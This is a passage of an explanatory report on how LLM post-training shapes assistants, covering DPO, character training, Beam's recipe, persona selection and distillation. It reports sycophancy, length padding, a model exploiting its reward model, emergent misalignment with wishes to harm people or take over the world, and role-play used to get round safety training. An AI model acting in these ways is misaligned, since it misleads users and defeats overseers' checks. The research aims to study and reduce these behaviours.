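p*(y|x) ∝ p_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The best possible model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this solution to do without a reward model. Rearranging the formula gives an answer's reward as β · log(p*/p_ref) plus a constant. The constant is the same for every answer to the request, so it cancels out of the reward gap. DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. If training has doubled the probability of the better answer and halved that of the worse one, the implied reward gap at β = 0.1 is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. DPO takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate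 text during training, but it learns only from answers already in the dataset. Zephyr's preference training used DPO.

### How a slight taste becomes a strong habit

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. SFT on the chosen answers would teach the model to write the longer one 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the same choices would score the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, the exact solution makes the longer answer e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, times as probable as the shorter one, so the model would write it 98 percent of the time.

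Training seldom reaches the exact solution, and real rewards depend on much more than length. But the calculation explains how an assistant can become more long-winded than any of its raters wanted. The reward model learns only from which answers raters preferred. If raters tend to prefer longer answers because they are more complete, the model may learn to reward length itself, and the assistant can then raise its score by padding.

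The assistant can learn to agree with users in the same way. A rater sees at once whether an answer is warm and supportive, but has to do some work to find out whether it is right. When a user describes a weak business plan, the rater may prefer the encouraging answer to the accurate one, especially if the rater is the user. Over many comparisons, the assistant learns to tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's account of exaggerated sycophancy as one example of an assistant's character going wrong.

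### Written principles in place of ratings

Human comparisons are slow to collect and don't show the reasons behind them. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, states the reasons in a constitution, a plain-text list of principles. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the model uses the constitution in two ways. It criticises and revises its own answers using a principle, which produces examples for SFT. It also compares answers by judging, for instance, whether one is truthful or encourages violence. These comparisons then replace human ones in reinforcement learning.

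If a developer changes a principle, a model can redo all the comparisons, whereas new guidelines for human raters would mean paying for new ratings. Human judgement still matters, because people choose the principles and the judge model learned to interpret them from human text. The principles Anthropic published in May 2023 drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the company's own research. RLHF Book stresses that such a constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves.

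Companies now apply similar methods to an assistant's character as well as the content of its answers. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog in 2026 that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its model's alignment more broadly. OpenAI described the traits as a starting point for research and left open which values AI systems should have.

### Eleven characters from handwritten constitutions

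The large companies have not published the full details of their character training, so Maiya and colleagues built an open version. They trained three small assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to take on eleven characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. The process had three stages:

1. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each character. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
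2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of requests with the constitution in its prompt. The small model answered the same requests without it. DPO then treated the larger model's answer as the better one in every pair.
3. The resulting model wrote about itself. It gave 1,000 responses to each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself. It also wrote 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both sides as the same character. The researchers used all 12,000 texts for SFT.

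Nobody had to compare answers in the second stage, because the researchers already knew which answer was generated with the constitution in the prompt. Like context distillation, this stage trains a long prompt into the weights. The third stage adds details that are not in the constitution. For example, a version of Llama trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

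The training mostly changed the characters' manner. When asked where to buy steroids, they all declined to help, but the sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the caring one gently suggested healthier approaches.

To test how stable the characters were, the researchers had the original assistant answer a question, then gave the conversation to the trained model with the request "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the intended character from the second answer. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.79 after the second stage to 0.95 after the third for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The self-written texts therefore made the characters more stable, although it isn't clear whether the biographies or the conversations contributed more.

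In 57 to 93 percent of comparisons, a judge model, GLM 4.5 Air, also rated the fully trained models more coherent than the original models prompted to play a character. These scores may be too high, because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the preferred answers for the second stage. The fully trained models also won 75 to 88 percent of comparisons with models that had stopped after the second stage. The bias matters less there, because both sets of models had been trained on GLM's answers.

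Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training has little or no effect on general abilities, except for the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But the loving version of Qwen lost about 7 points on TruthfulQA and gained more than 10 on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Both changes are far larger than the margins of error.

### Beam's conversations

Reflection AI, an American company, released the weights of its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. The company designed Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, to finish tasks in fewer tokens than other models of its size (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). It scores below the best Chinese open models on a test of command-line work. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a current model learns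 to converse.

Reflection first trained two teacher models from the same midtrained model. The agentic teacher specialised in programming, mathematics and other long tasks, and the alignment teacher in conversation, accuracy, following instructions and safety. The company then distilled both into the model it released. The alignment teacher's SFT data had these parts:

| Part of the data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
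|---|---|---|
| Data shared with the agentic teacher | 58.0% | 56.2% |
| Working with users and tools | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 15.1% | 24.5% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Following instructions over several turns | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Safety, admitting ignorance and identity | 3.0% | 0.2% |

Ordinary multi-turn conversations made up about 15 percent of the examples and a quarter of the tokens. Each began with a real user's request from a version of WildChat that runs to August 2025, and a simulated user continued the conversation. These conversations had between 1 and 32 turns, whereas UltraChat's had at most seven rounds.

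Reflection filtered the material in several ways:

- To limit WildChat's templated prompts, the team kept no more than three identical prompts from each cluster.
- It cut a conversation short when the assistant repeated an earlier answer word for word, or when a judge model considered the user's next message unnecessary.
- It removed conversations in which the assistant revealed its system prompt for no good reason, and those with text in languages other than English.
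- When a request needed live data or a tool that the assistant didn't have, the team removed answers that guessed instead of admitting this.

The last filter matters because a model trained on guesses learns to guess. However, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in June 2026 that removing SFT examples with unwanted properties often works surprisingly poorly.

### Judges and human raters in Beam's training

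After SFT, the alignment teacher went through reinforcement learning. For helpfulness, a judge model compared the teacher's answer to a request with a fixed answer from another model. The judge used nine criteria, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, each corresponding to a reward between 0 and 1.

To deal with position bias, the team kept the two answers in the same order for all attempts at a request. GRPO only compares attempts with one another, so a bonus they all receive cancels out. The judge also tended to favour long answers, so the team subtracted a penalty for length.

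This part of the training used only the first message of each conversation. The model practised longer conversations in other tasks. In 59 percent of the tasks with tools, it helped a simulated user who might reveal details only when asked, in episodes of about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too, a habit *CollabLLM*'s assistant had also acquired. Reflection reduced these questions by adding two graders to the helpfulness reward, one that penalised needless content such as follow-up questions and one that penalised asking for clarification instead of answering. It weighted each penalty according to how often the grader's judgments matched human labels.

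People still ultimately decided what counted as helpful. Every two weeks, annotators rated the newest model's answers to 200–300 prompts, and the team used their ratings to recalibrate its judges. Five people rated each pair, and the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most. This makes the labels more consistent but discards the two most unusual ratings for each pair.

Repeating the ratings was necessary because people's priorities changed as the model improved. They cared most about coverage while its answers were weak, and focus became more important as the answers got better. A judge calibrated only at the start would have kept rewarding coverage after people had begun to want shorter answers.

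The first version of the recipe also showed why a reward model needs monitoring. Scores on the team's separate conversation test peaked early, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its reward. The team fixed this with stronger judges and repairs to the reward. In the end, the test predicted that Beam would win 56.5 percent of comparisons with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the judge was well calibrated for this pair of models, though Beam's advantage is modest.

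### Learning when not to answer

Copying other people's answers can't teach a model when to answer a factual question and when to admit ignorance, because that depends on what that particular model knows, which a person writing examples can't tell. Reflection gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an admission of ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average reward for answering is also p, so answering is the better choice only when p is above one half.

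At first, the model rarely produced admissions of ignorance, so reinforcement learning had few such answers to reward. The team therefore first fine-tuned it on examples from an earlier version of Beam, two thirds of which were admissions of ignorance. Reinforcement learning then taught it when to use them. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers to 41 percent of the test questions it had declined with little reasoning when it reasoned for longer. Afterwards, that figure was 12 percent. Because the training added no new facts, it reduced wrong answers without increasing right ones.

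### Merging the two teachers

To make the final model, Reflection fine-tuned another copy of the midtrained model on both teachers' SFT data and on answers that the teachers had written. This student still fell short of them. The team then had the student write its own answers and compared its forecast at every token with a teacher's, using the loss

D_KL( p_student ‖ p_teacher )

SFT minimises a divergence from the example data to the model, which penalises the model for missing things that the examples contain. Reversing the divergence penalises a student model for writing things that its teacher would not. Because the student writes the text it is trained on, it also gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes create. One of the two teachers, the alignment teacher, supervised all the conversational tasks, while either could supervise instruction-following tasks. The student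 recovered most of both teachers' performance.

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that other developers, including DeepSeek and NVIDIA, now merge specialists in this way. It also reports that reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as much processor time as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, and at least 1.7 times as much for Beam. Conversation probably accounts for little of that increase, since Reflection describes shorter runs for the alignment teacher.

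### Predicting which habits reinforcement learning amplifies

Reflection wanted to know before a training run which of the fine-tuned model's habits would spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* borrows an idea from population genetics, where a trait's future depends on how common it is and how much advantage it gives. In each batch, a behaviour's log-weight changes by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, and Ā is the average advantage of those answers, meaning how far their rewards lie above or below the group's average in standard deviations. κη is a single constant for how fast the training recipe learns.

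Suppose answers with a certain habit score g standard deviations higher than answers without it. Advantages average zero across the group, so answers with the habit have an average advantage of (1 − π)g and the others have −πg. Applying the first formula to both and subtracting gives the change in the habit's log-odds, L = log(π/(1 − π)):

dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Here t is training time, measured in batches. A habit spreads if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays about as common as SFT left it if g is close to zero. How common the habit is at the start also affects how fast it changes. For a habit in 20 percent of answers, π(1 − π) is 0.16, and for one in 0.1 percent it is about 0.001, so with the same g the log-odds of the first change about 160 times as fast. That is why the team had to use SFT to introduce admissions of ignorance before it could reinforce them.

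The team measured π and g from a few dozen groups of scored answers before training began, and fitted κη once, on a single completed run. The equation correctly predicted whether certain kinds of misbehaviour would increase or decrease under different rewards. Reflection used these predictions to choose filters and change rewards, for example to reduce rigid templates and needless formatting in answers.

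A related equation predicts the reward itself:

dR/dt = κη · σ_R

R is the reward and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same request. If all attempts score the same, the model can't learn from comparing them and the reward stops rising. Across 318 training runs, the equation's predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler method, which predicts gains from the best result the model can reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46. These results test only the reward equation, not the one for habits, and all the runs came from one company's work on one model.

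Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning sometimes changes little. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only SFT after pretraining. The two sets of models had very similar scores on safety tests covering harmful answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The researchers caution that other model families may differ. Reflection, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning could greatly change how often such behaviours occurred. Both results would fit the habit equation if Gemini's later rewards were almost neutral towards the behaviours tested, but neither team checked this.

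Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for the same problem. It measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers who find a harmful trait spreading can change the pressure responsible.

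## Does post-training create the assistant or draw it out of the base model?

Post-training does both. A base model already has most of the knowledge an assistant uses, and a thousand examples or a good prompt can get it to write in an assistant's style. Longer post-training also improves abilities such as mathematical reasoning. The assistant's character seems to come largely from the people and fictional characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining, although post-training can add arbitrary habits.

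### A thousand chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. The researchers collected 750 from the web, including wikiHow articles, Reddit stories and highly rated Stack Exchange answers. They wrote another 200 themselves, in the even tone of a helpful assistant, and took 50 from older research tasks.

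Paid raters then compared the model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 requests. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, Bard's 58 percent and text-davinci-003's 65 percent. These figures include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate test with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples didn't improve the answers, but filtering the examples for quality did.

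None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation. The model could still refer back to earlier messages, but in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow the request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 conversations to the data and retrained the model, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The test was small, but 30 examples are surely too few to teach a model to converse from scratch.

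LIMA was less reliable than commercial assistants. Only 13 of its training examples showed the assistant declining any part of a harmful request, and it gave unsafe answers to four of the ten test requests with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's noisy dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine. The researchers wrote most of the test requests themselves. They split into two groups to keep training and test requests apart, but acknowledged that the groups had significant contact.

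### Assistant-like answers from a prompt

If fine-tuning mainly changes format, a base model and its fine-tuned version should predict mostly the same words. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They used Llama 2's chat version to answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

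The base model's first choice matched the post-trained model's token 77.7 percent of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three choices 92.2 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and they became rarer later in the answer. The two models usually agreed on the tokens that stated facts.

This is good evidence that the facts came from pretraining, but it makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always continues from words that the chat model has already chosen. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and one of them could be the "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal.

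Lin and colleagues also built a prompt, called URIAL, from three example answers and a description of a helpful assistant. At 1,011 tokens, it is much shorter than the fourteen-conversation prompt that Anthropic's researchers used in 2021. OpenAI's models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety:

| Base model | With the URIAL prompt | The developer's own assistant |
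|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The URIAL prompt worked best with the stronger base models. Its examples imitate ChatGPT's usual style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary, so a judge from the same company may have scored the answers too generously. Human comparisons supported the results, although people may like that style too. The open models were weak at coding and mathematics with or without URIAL, and Lin and colleagues wrote that such tasks may still need training.

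### What longer post-training adds

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) measured ability separately from manner. It compared two copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the LIMA copy got 14.7 percent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 percent. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics copy's less than 1 percent. A judge can miss a large difference in ability when the weaker model has the better manner. LIMA's own evidence was mainly preferences between open-ended answers, so it is less convincing about ability.

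Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' errors by type. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to 7,500. The researchers allow for two explanations: the models may have learned new reasoning, or they may have learned to use an existing ability more reliably.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure how much a base model lacks. They define the complexity of a task T as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score δ with the help of a model whose weights are θ:

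C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. LIMA's examples and URIAL's prompt can be measured on the same scale because both are extra information someone has to supply.

The tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some of them, a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong results. But getting the best results out of a base model often took megabytes or gigabytes, while a post-trained model matched them with a program several orders of magnitude shorter. Pretraining therefore made good performance possible, and post-training made it much easier to reach. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so a shorter program for the base model may exist.

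*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each add abilities or merely bring out existing ones. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced on its own. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model may only amplify what is already there, because an answer the model almost never gives at first needs an enormous reward to become common.

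Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both views. In one study, models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining data. In another, small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn the skill from scratch. Post-training can also change how a model processes text well before it chooses its words. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced one such change, in how models use a text to answer a question about it, to weights in their early layers.

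### A simulation of the people who wrote the answers

The assistant also has a recognisable voice and manner, and accounts differ on where they come from. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, a talk for a general audience, former OpenAI researcher Karpathy (2025) describes using ChatGPT as talking to a simulation of a human labeler, usually an expert paid to write ideal answers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher explains what ask the AI really means* also quotes him as saying that users are asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler".

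Suppose someone asks a model for the ten best sights in Amsterdam. If a labeler answered a similar question, the model imitates that answer. Otherwise, it combines what it learned about Amsterdam in pretraining with the labelers' way of answering.

This describes the goal of SFT well and usefully corrects the idea that the answer comes from an all-knowing machine. But it fits newer assistants less well, because other models now write most of their example answers. Karpathy also treats reinforcement learning separately, since it can lead a model to solutions that no labeler wrote.

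One of Karpathy's own examples suggests that the assistant's character can also come from pretraining. Falcon 7B, an open model, produces responses that name OpenAI as its developer. Karpathy attributes this to the many mentions of ChatGPT on the web rather than to training on OpenAI's data. If he is right, the model's post-training examples didn't cover who built it, and it reproduced an AI character from its pretraining data instead.

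### A character selected from many

Under the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then normally selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, because some characters would be more likely than others to give that answer.

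In its strictest form, the idea works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(answer | character) · P(character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 98 percent probability to the Assistant being a careful programmer and 2 percent to it being a malicious one. The careful programmer would write a security hole into a program one time in a hundred, and the malicious one nine times in ten. One example with such a hole raises the probability of malice to 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 65 percent. A second raises it to more than 99 percent. These numbers are invented, and Marks and colleagues think the strict form of this view goes somewhat beyond the evidence, but the calculation shows how a narrow set of examples could change the Assistant's whole character.

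The persona selection model explains some odd behaviour that labelers are unlikely to have taught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that draws on human characters could easily make such mistakes.

### How narrow bad examples spread

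A 2025 result from Betley and colleagues separates the two accounts more clearly. They trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models' replies in conversations unrelated to programming then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on wrong answers to medical questions can have a similar effect.

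A simulation of the people who wrote the insecure code should write insecure code too, but the training examples don't include how those people talk about humanity. Under the persona selection model, the explanation is that someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to have other bad intentions. The same reasoning applies to models that were trained to use archaic names for birds and then said that the United States has 38 states, as if they were living in the nineteenth century.

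This explanation came after the result, which makes it weaker than a prediction, but two further findings support it. The first comes from inoculation prompting, in which researchers keep the insecure code but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for it. A model trained on these examples doesn't become broadly misaligned. In the calculation above, a careful programmer would now be about as likely as a malicious one to write the code, so the example wouldn't be evidence of malice.

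Researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was stronger in the misaligned versions. Adjusting this pattern could increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something the model already had.

Other evidence suggests that post-training changes more than the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the result that led to the poisoning plan 1 percent of the time. Across many variations of the message, its base model gave the harmless result a probability of about 50 percent.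 Because the model was continuing the user's words, a preference confined to the Assistant character should have made no difference.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activity of three open models. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, known as activations, and a consistent difference between two kinds of text corresponds to a direction in that space. The team had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and calculated

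v = mean activation as the default Assistant − mean activation in other roles

This direction v is the Assistant Axis. It also closely matched the main way the roles differed, with evaluators and consultants near the Assistant and bards and ghosts at the opposite end.

To test whether the axis existed before post-training, the team took its direction from two post-trained models and added it to the activations of their base models. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to". When the team pushed them harder towards the Assistant, they wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. So the base models already associated the direction with helpful humans. Post-training seems to have added other associations, such as being an AI.

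The models could also move away from the Assistant. Conversations about code kept them close to it, but they drifted when a simulated user disclosed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Drift made harmful answers more likely, though not every role was harmful. To limit it, the team adjusted the activation h whenever it fell below a threshold τ on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

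Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, with v scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the position to 5. If the position is above 5, nothing changes. Applying the formula reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on requests that used role-play to get around safety training, without lowering scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely ties a model to the Assistant.

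However, the Assistant seems to be more than one of many characters the model can play. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features that Gemma 3 4B uses when it answers as itself, plays a role and writes a story. The played roles kept many of the Assistant's features and added their own, while characters in stories lacked most of the Assistant's features. When a user asks the model to be an English teacher, the result seems to be something like the Assistant playing a teacher. The features that most directly brought out the Assistant were few, so the finding needs confirmation in larger models.

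### Learning from characters in stories

If the Assistant shares its representation with human characters, training on stories about people might change the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* tested this in September 2026 by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The other 5,900 contain no insults or bad advice.

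A simulated user then asked the finished assistant for help with problems that were not in the stories, such as a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time.

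The assistant also learned a preference that no character stated. In one set of stories, the helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described body language that suggested they disliked the work. An assistant trained on these stories chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16 percent of the time. When trained instead on stories about helpers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, it chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time.

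To find out which characters influence the assistant most, the team gave helpful and dismissive characters different habits. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A second set of stories swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The trained assistant took on the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of tests and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. A prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the pattern, so the model had learned both habits and linked each to a type of character.

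The researchers call this the affinity effect and used it to investigate what the Assistant resembles. They gave otherwise identical helpers a cup or sweatshirt from either an elite or a less prestigious university. The Assistant adopted the elite group's habits 49.6 percent of the time and the other group's 21.7 percent of the time, although nobody is known to have trained it to identify with any university.

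The team thinks these results may conflict with the persona selection model. A story about two strangers gives no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, because an author need not resemble their characters. Pretraining is also unlikely to have supplied a character who talks about bees whenever someone says "don't". The team suggests instead that the model matches patterns between internal states. If a chat with a rude user puts the model in a state similar to the one it was in after an insult in a story, the behaviour that followed in the story becomes more likely.

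The results count against the idea that training merely picks out a ready-made character, since training can evidently give a character a new habit. But the conflict is limited, because Marks and colleagues also say that post-training refines the Assistant, and the affinity effect makes most sense if the model represents the Assistant much as it represents helpful people.

In the main experiments, the assistant wrote the stories at a user's request, so the training arguably did concern its own behaviour. But a base model trained on the stories as plain documents showed a similar affinity effect. The effect was much weaker when the team mixed the stories with text similar to pretraining data, so it is unclear how much ordinary fiction shapes commercial assistants.

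### A model with no separate post-training

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models that became assistants without a separate stage of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In September 2026, the French company PleIAs and its academic partners released SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of model-written text based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, and also includes tasks such as editing and creative writing. In a fifth of the question-and-answer examples, the right response is to refuse, correct the user or express doubt, so that a model doesn't learn to answer everything with confidence.

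The team trained one 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH, an otherwise identical one on Wikipedia pages, and a third on educational documents from the web. The SYNTH model could follow instructions straight away. The other two couldn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the team fine-tuned them on conversations and practice questions. Even then, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones. The SYNTH model did worse than some other small models on tests that require broad knowledge of the web.

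The result shows that the order of the stages isn't essential, as long as the model trains on examples of an assistant at some point. Developers who put instruction data into midtraining already provide such examples before post-training. But the result doesn't show that post-training is unnecessary, because the pretraining text included the material that developers normally use in post-training, and the models that wrote it had learned from a larger assistant's answers.

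A model like this has no earlier base model from which to draw the assistant out, so it could be a good test of the persona selection model. SYNTH contains far fewer kinds of character than the web does. If emergent misalignment depends on characters learned in pretraining, training this model on narrow bad examples should change its behaviour less broadly.

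## What does a model take over from the model that taught it?

A student model copies its teacher's style easily, and it can learn skills such as mathematical reasoning if the examples show the steps. It gains much less of the teacher's general knowledge, and training it on facts it doesn't already know can make it more likely to make things up. Some students also give the teacher's name as their own, or pick up one of the teacher's preferences even though it is never mentioned in their training data.

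### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

By early 2023, Alpaca and Vicuna seemed to have nearly caught up with ChatGPT at very little cost. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this impression in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which.

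The workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. These are the scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, where ChatGPT scored 31:

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT data | ChatGPT data resembling the test |
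|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The scores in the middle column may have fallen partly because of how the answers were formatted. The test counts only exact matches, and the researchers suspected that conversational training data conflicted with the tests. Still, there is no sign that the students gained general knowledge.

The last column shows the effect of 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. They closed nearly two thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. A set that small can't have contained many of the test's answers, so the model probably became better at recalling facts it already had.

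The crowd workers were impressed because the students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the student trained on the most data and 83 percent for a second answer from ChatGPT. In one example, ChatGPT and a student both explained the difference between two reinforcement learning methods with an overview, a list and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the student's was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject would have had to look it up to notice the errors.

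Some of what the students copied was useful. They learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did, so they wrote less toxic text than the base model. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation is a cheap way to give a model an assistant's manner, but that starting from a better base model does more to improve the assistant's ability.

### Why reasoning transferred better

From 2025 onwards, developers did raise student models' abilities with small sets of model-written examples that contained reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. *OpenThoughts* (2025) explains that this became possible when users could see the traces of models such as DeepSeek-R1.

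Some of the datasets were tiny. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists s1, which has 1,000 examples with traces from Google's Gemini; a second version of s1, with traces from DeepSeek-R1; and LIMO, which has 817 examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites findings from s1 and LIMO that about 1,000 good traces are enough to drastically improve a student model's mathematics.

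A trace gives the student more to learn from than an answer does. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24. If the example contains only "408", the student has to predict the result in one step. If the example first gives 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, each prediction is much easier, and the same procedure works for other numbers. Learning a fact, such as who owns the rights to a song, doesn't help the student with other songs.

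The students had changed too. Many started from Qwen2.5 models, which were much stronger than LLaMA, and Alibaba had already trained the mathematical versions on questions and answers. Developers also tested the students on the kind of problem they had been trained on. Gudibande and colleagues had also succeeded in 2023 when their training data resembled the test. The newer results therefore contradict theirs less than they seem to, but it's hard to say how much each difference matters because the data, students and tests all changed at once.

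*NaturalThoughts* argues that traces can add ways of reasoning that reinforcement learning alone would not. That may be true, but a student that improves this much from 1,000 examples must already have had most of the ability it needed.

### How correct answers can teach a model to invent

Suppose a demonstration correctly names the birthplace of an obscure painter, and the student's pretraining included nothing about that person. Training then rewards the student for stating a specific fact it doesn't know, and it may start making up answers to other questions.

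In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions drawn from Wikidata. They had the model attempt each question 170 times, using different example prompts and some randomness, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. 36 percent of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

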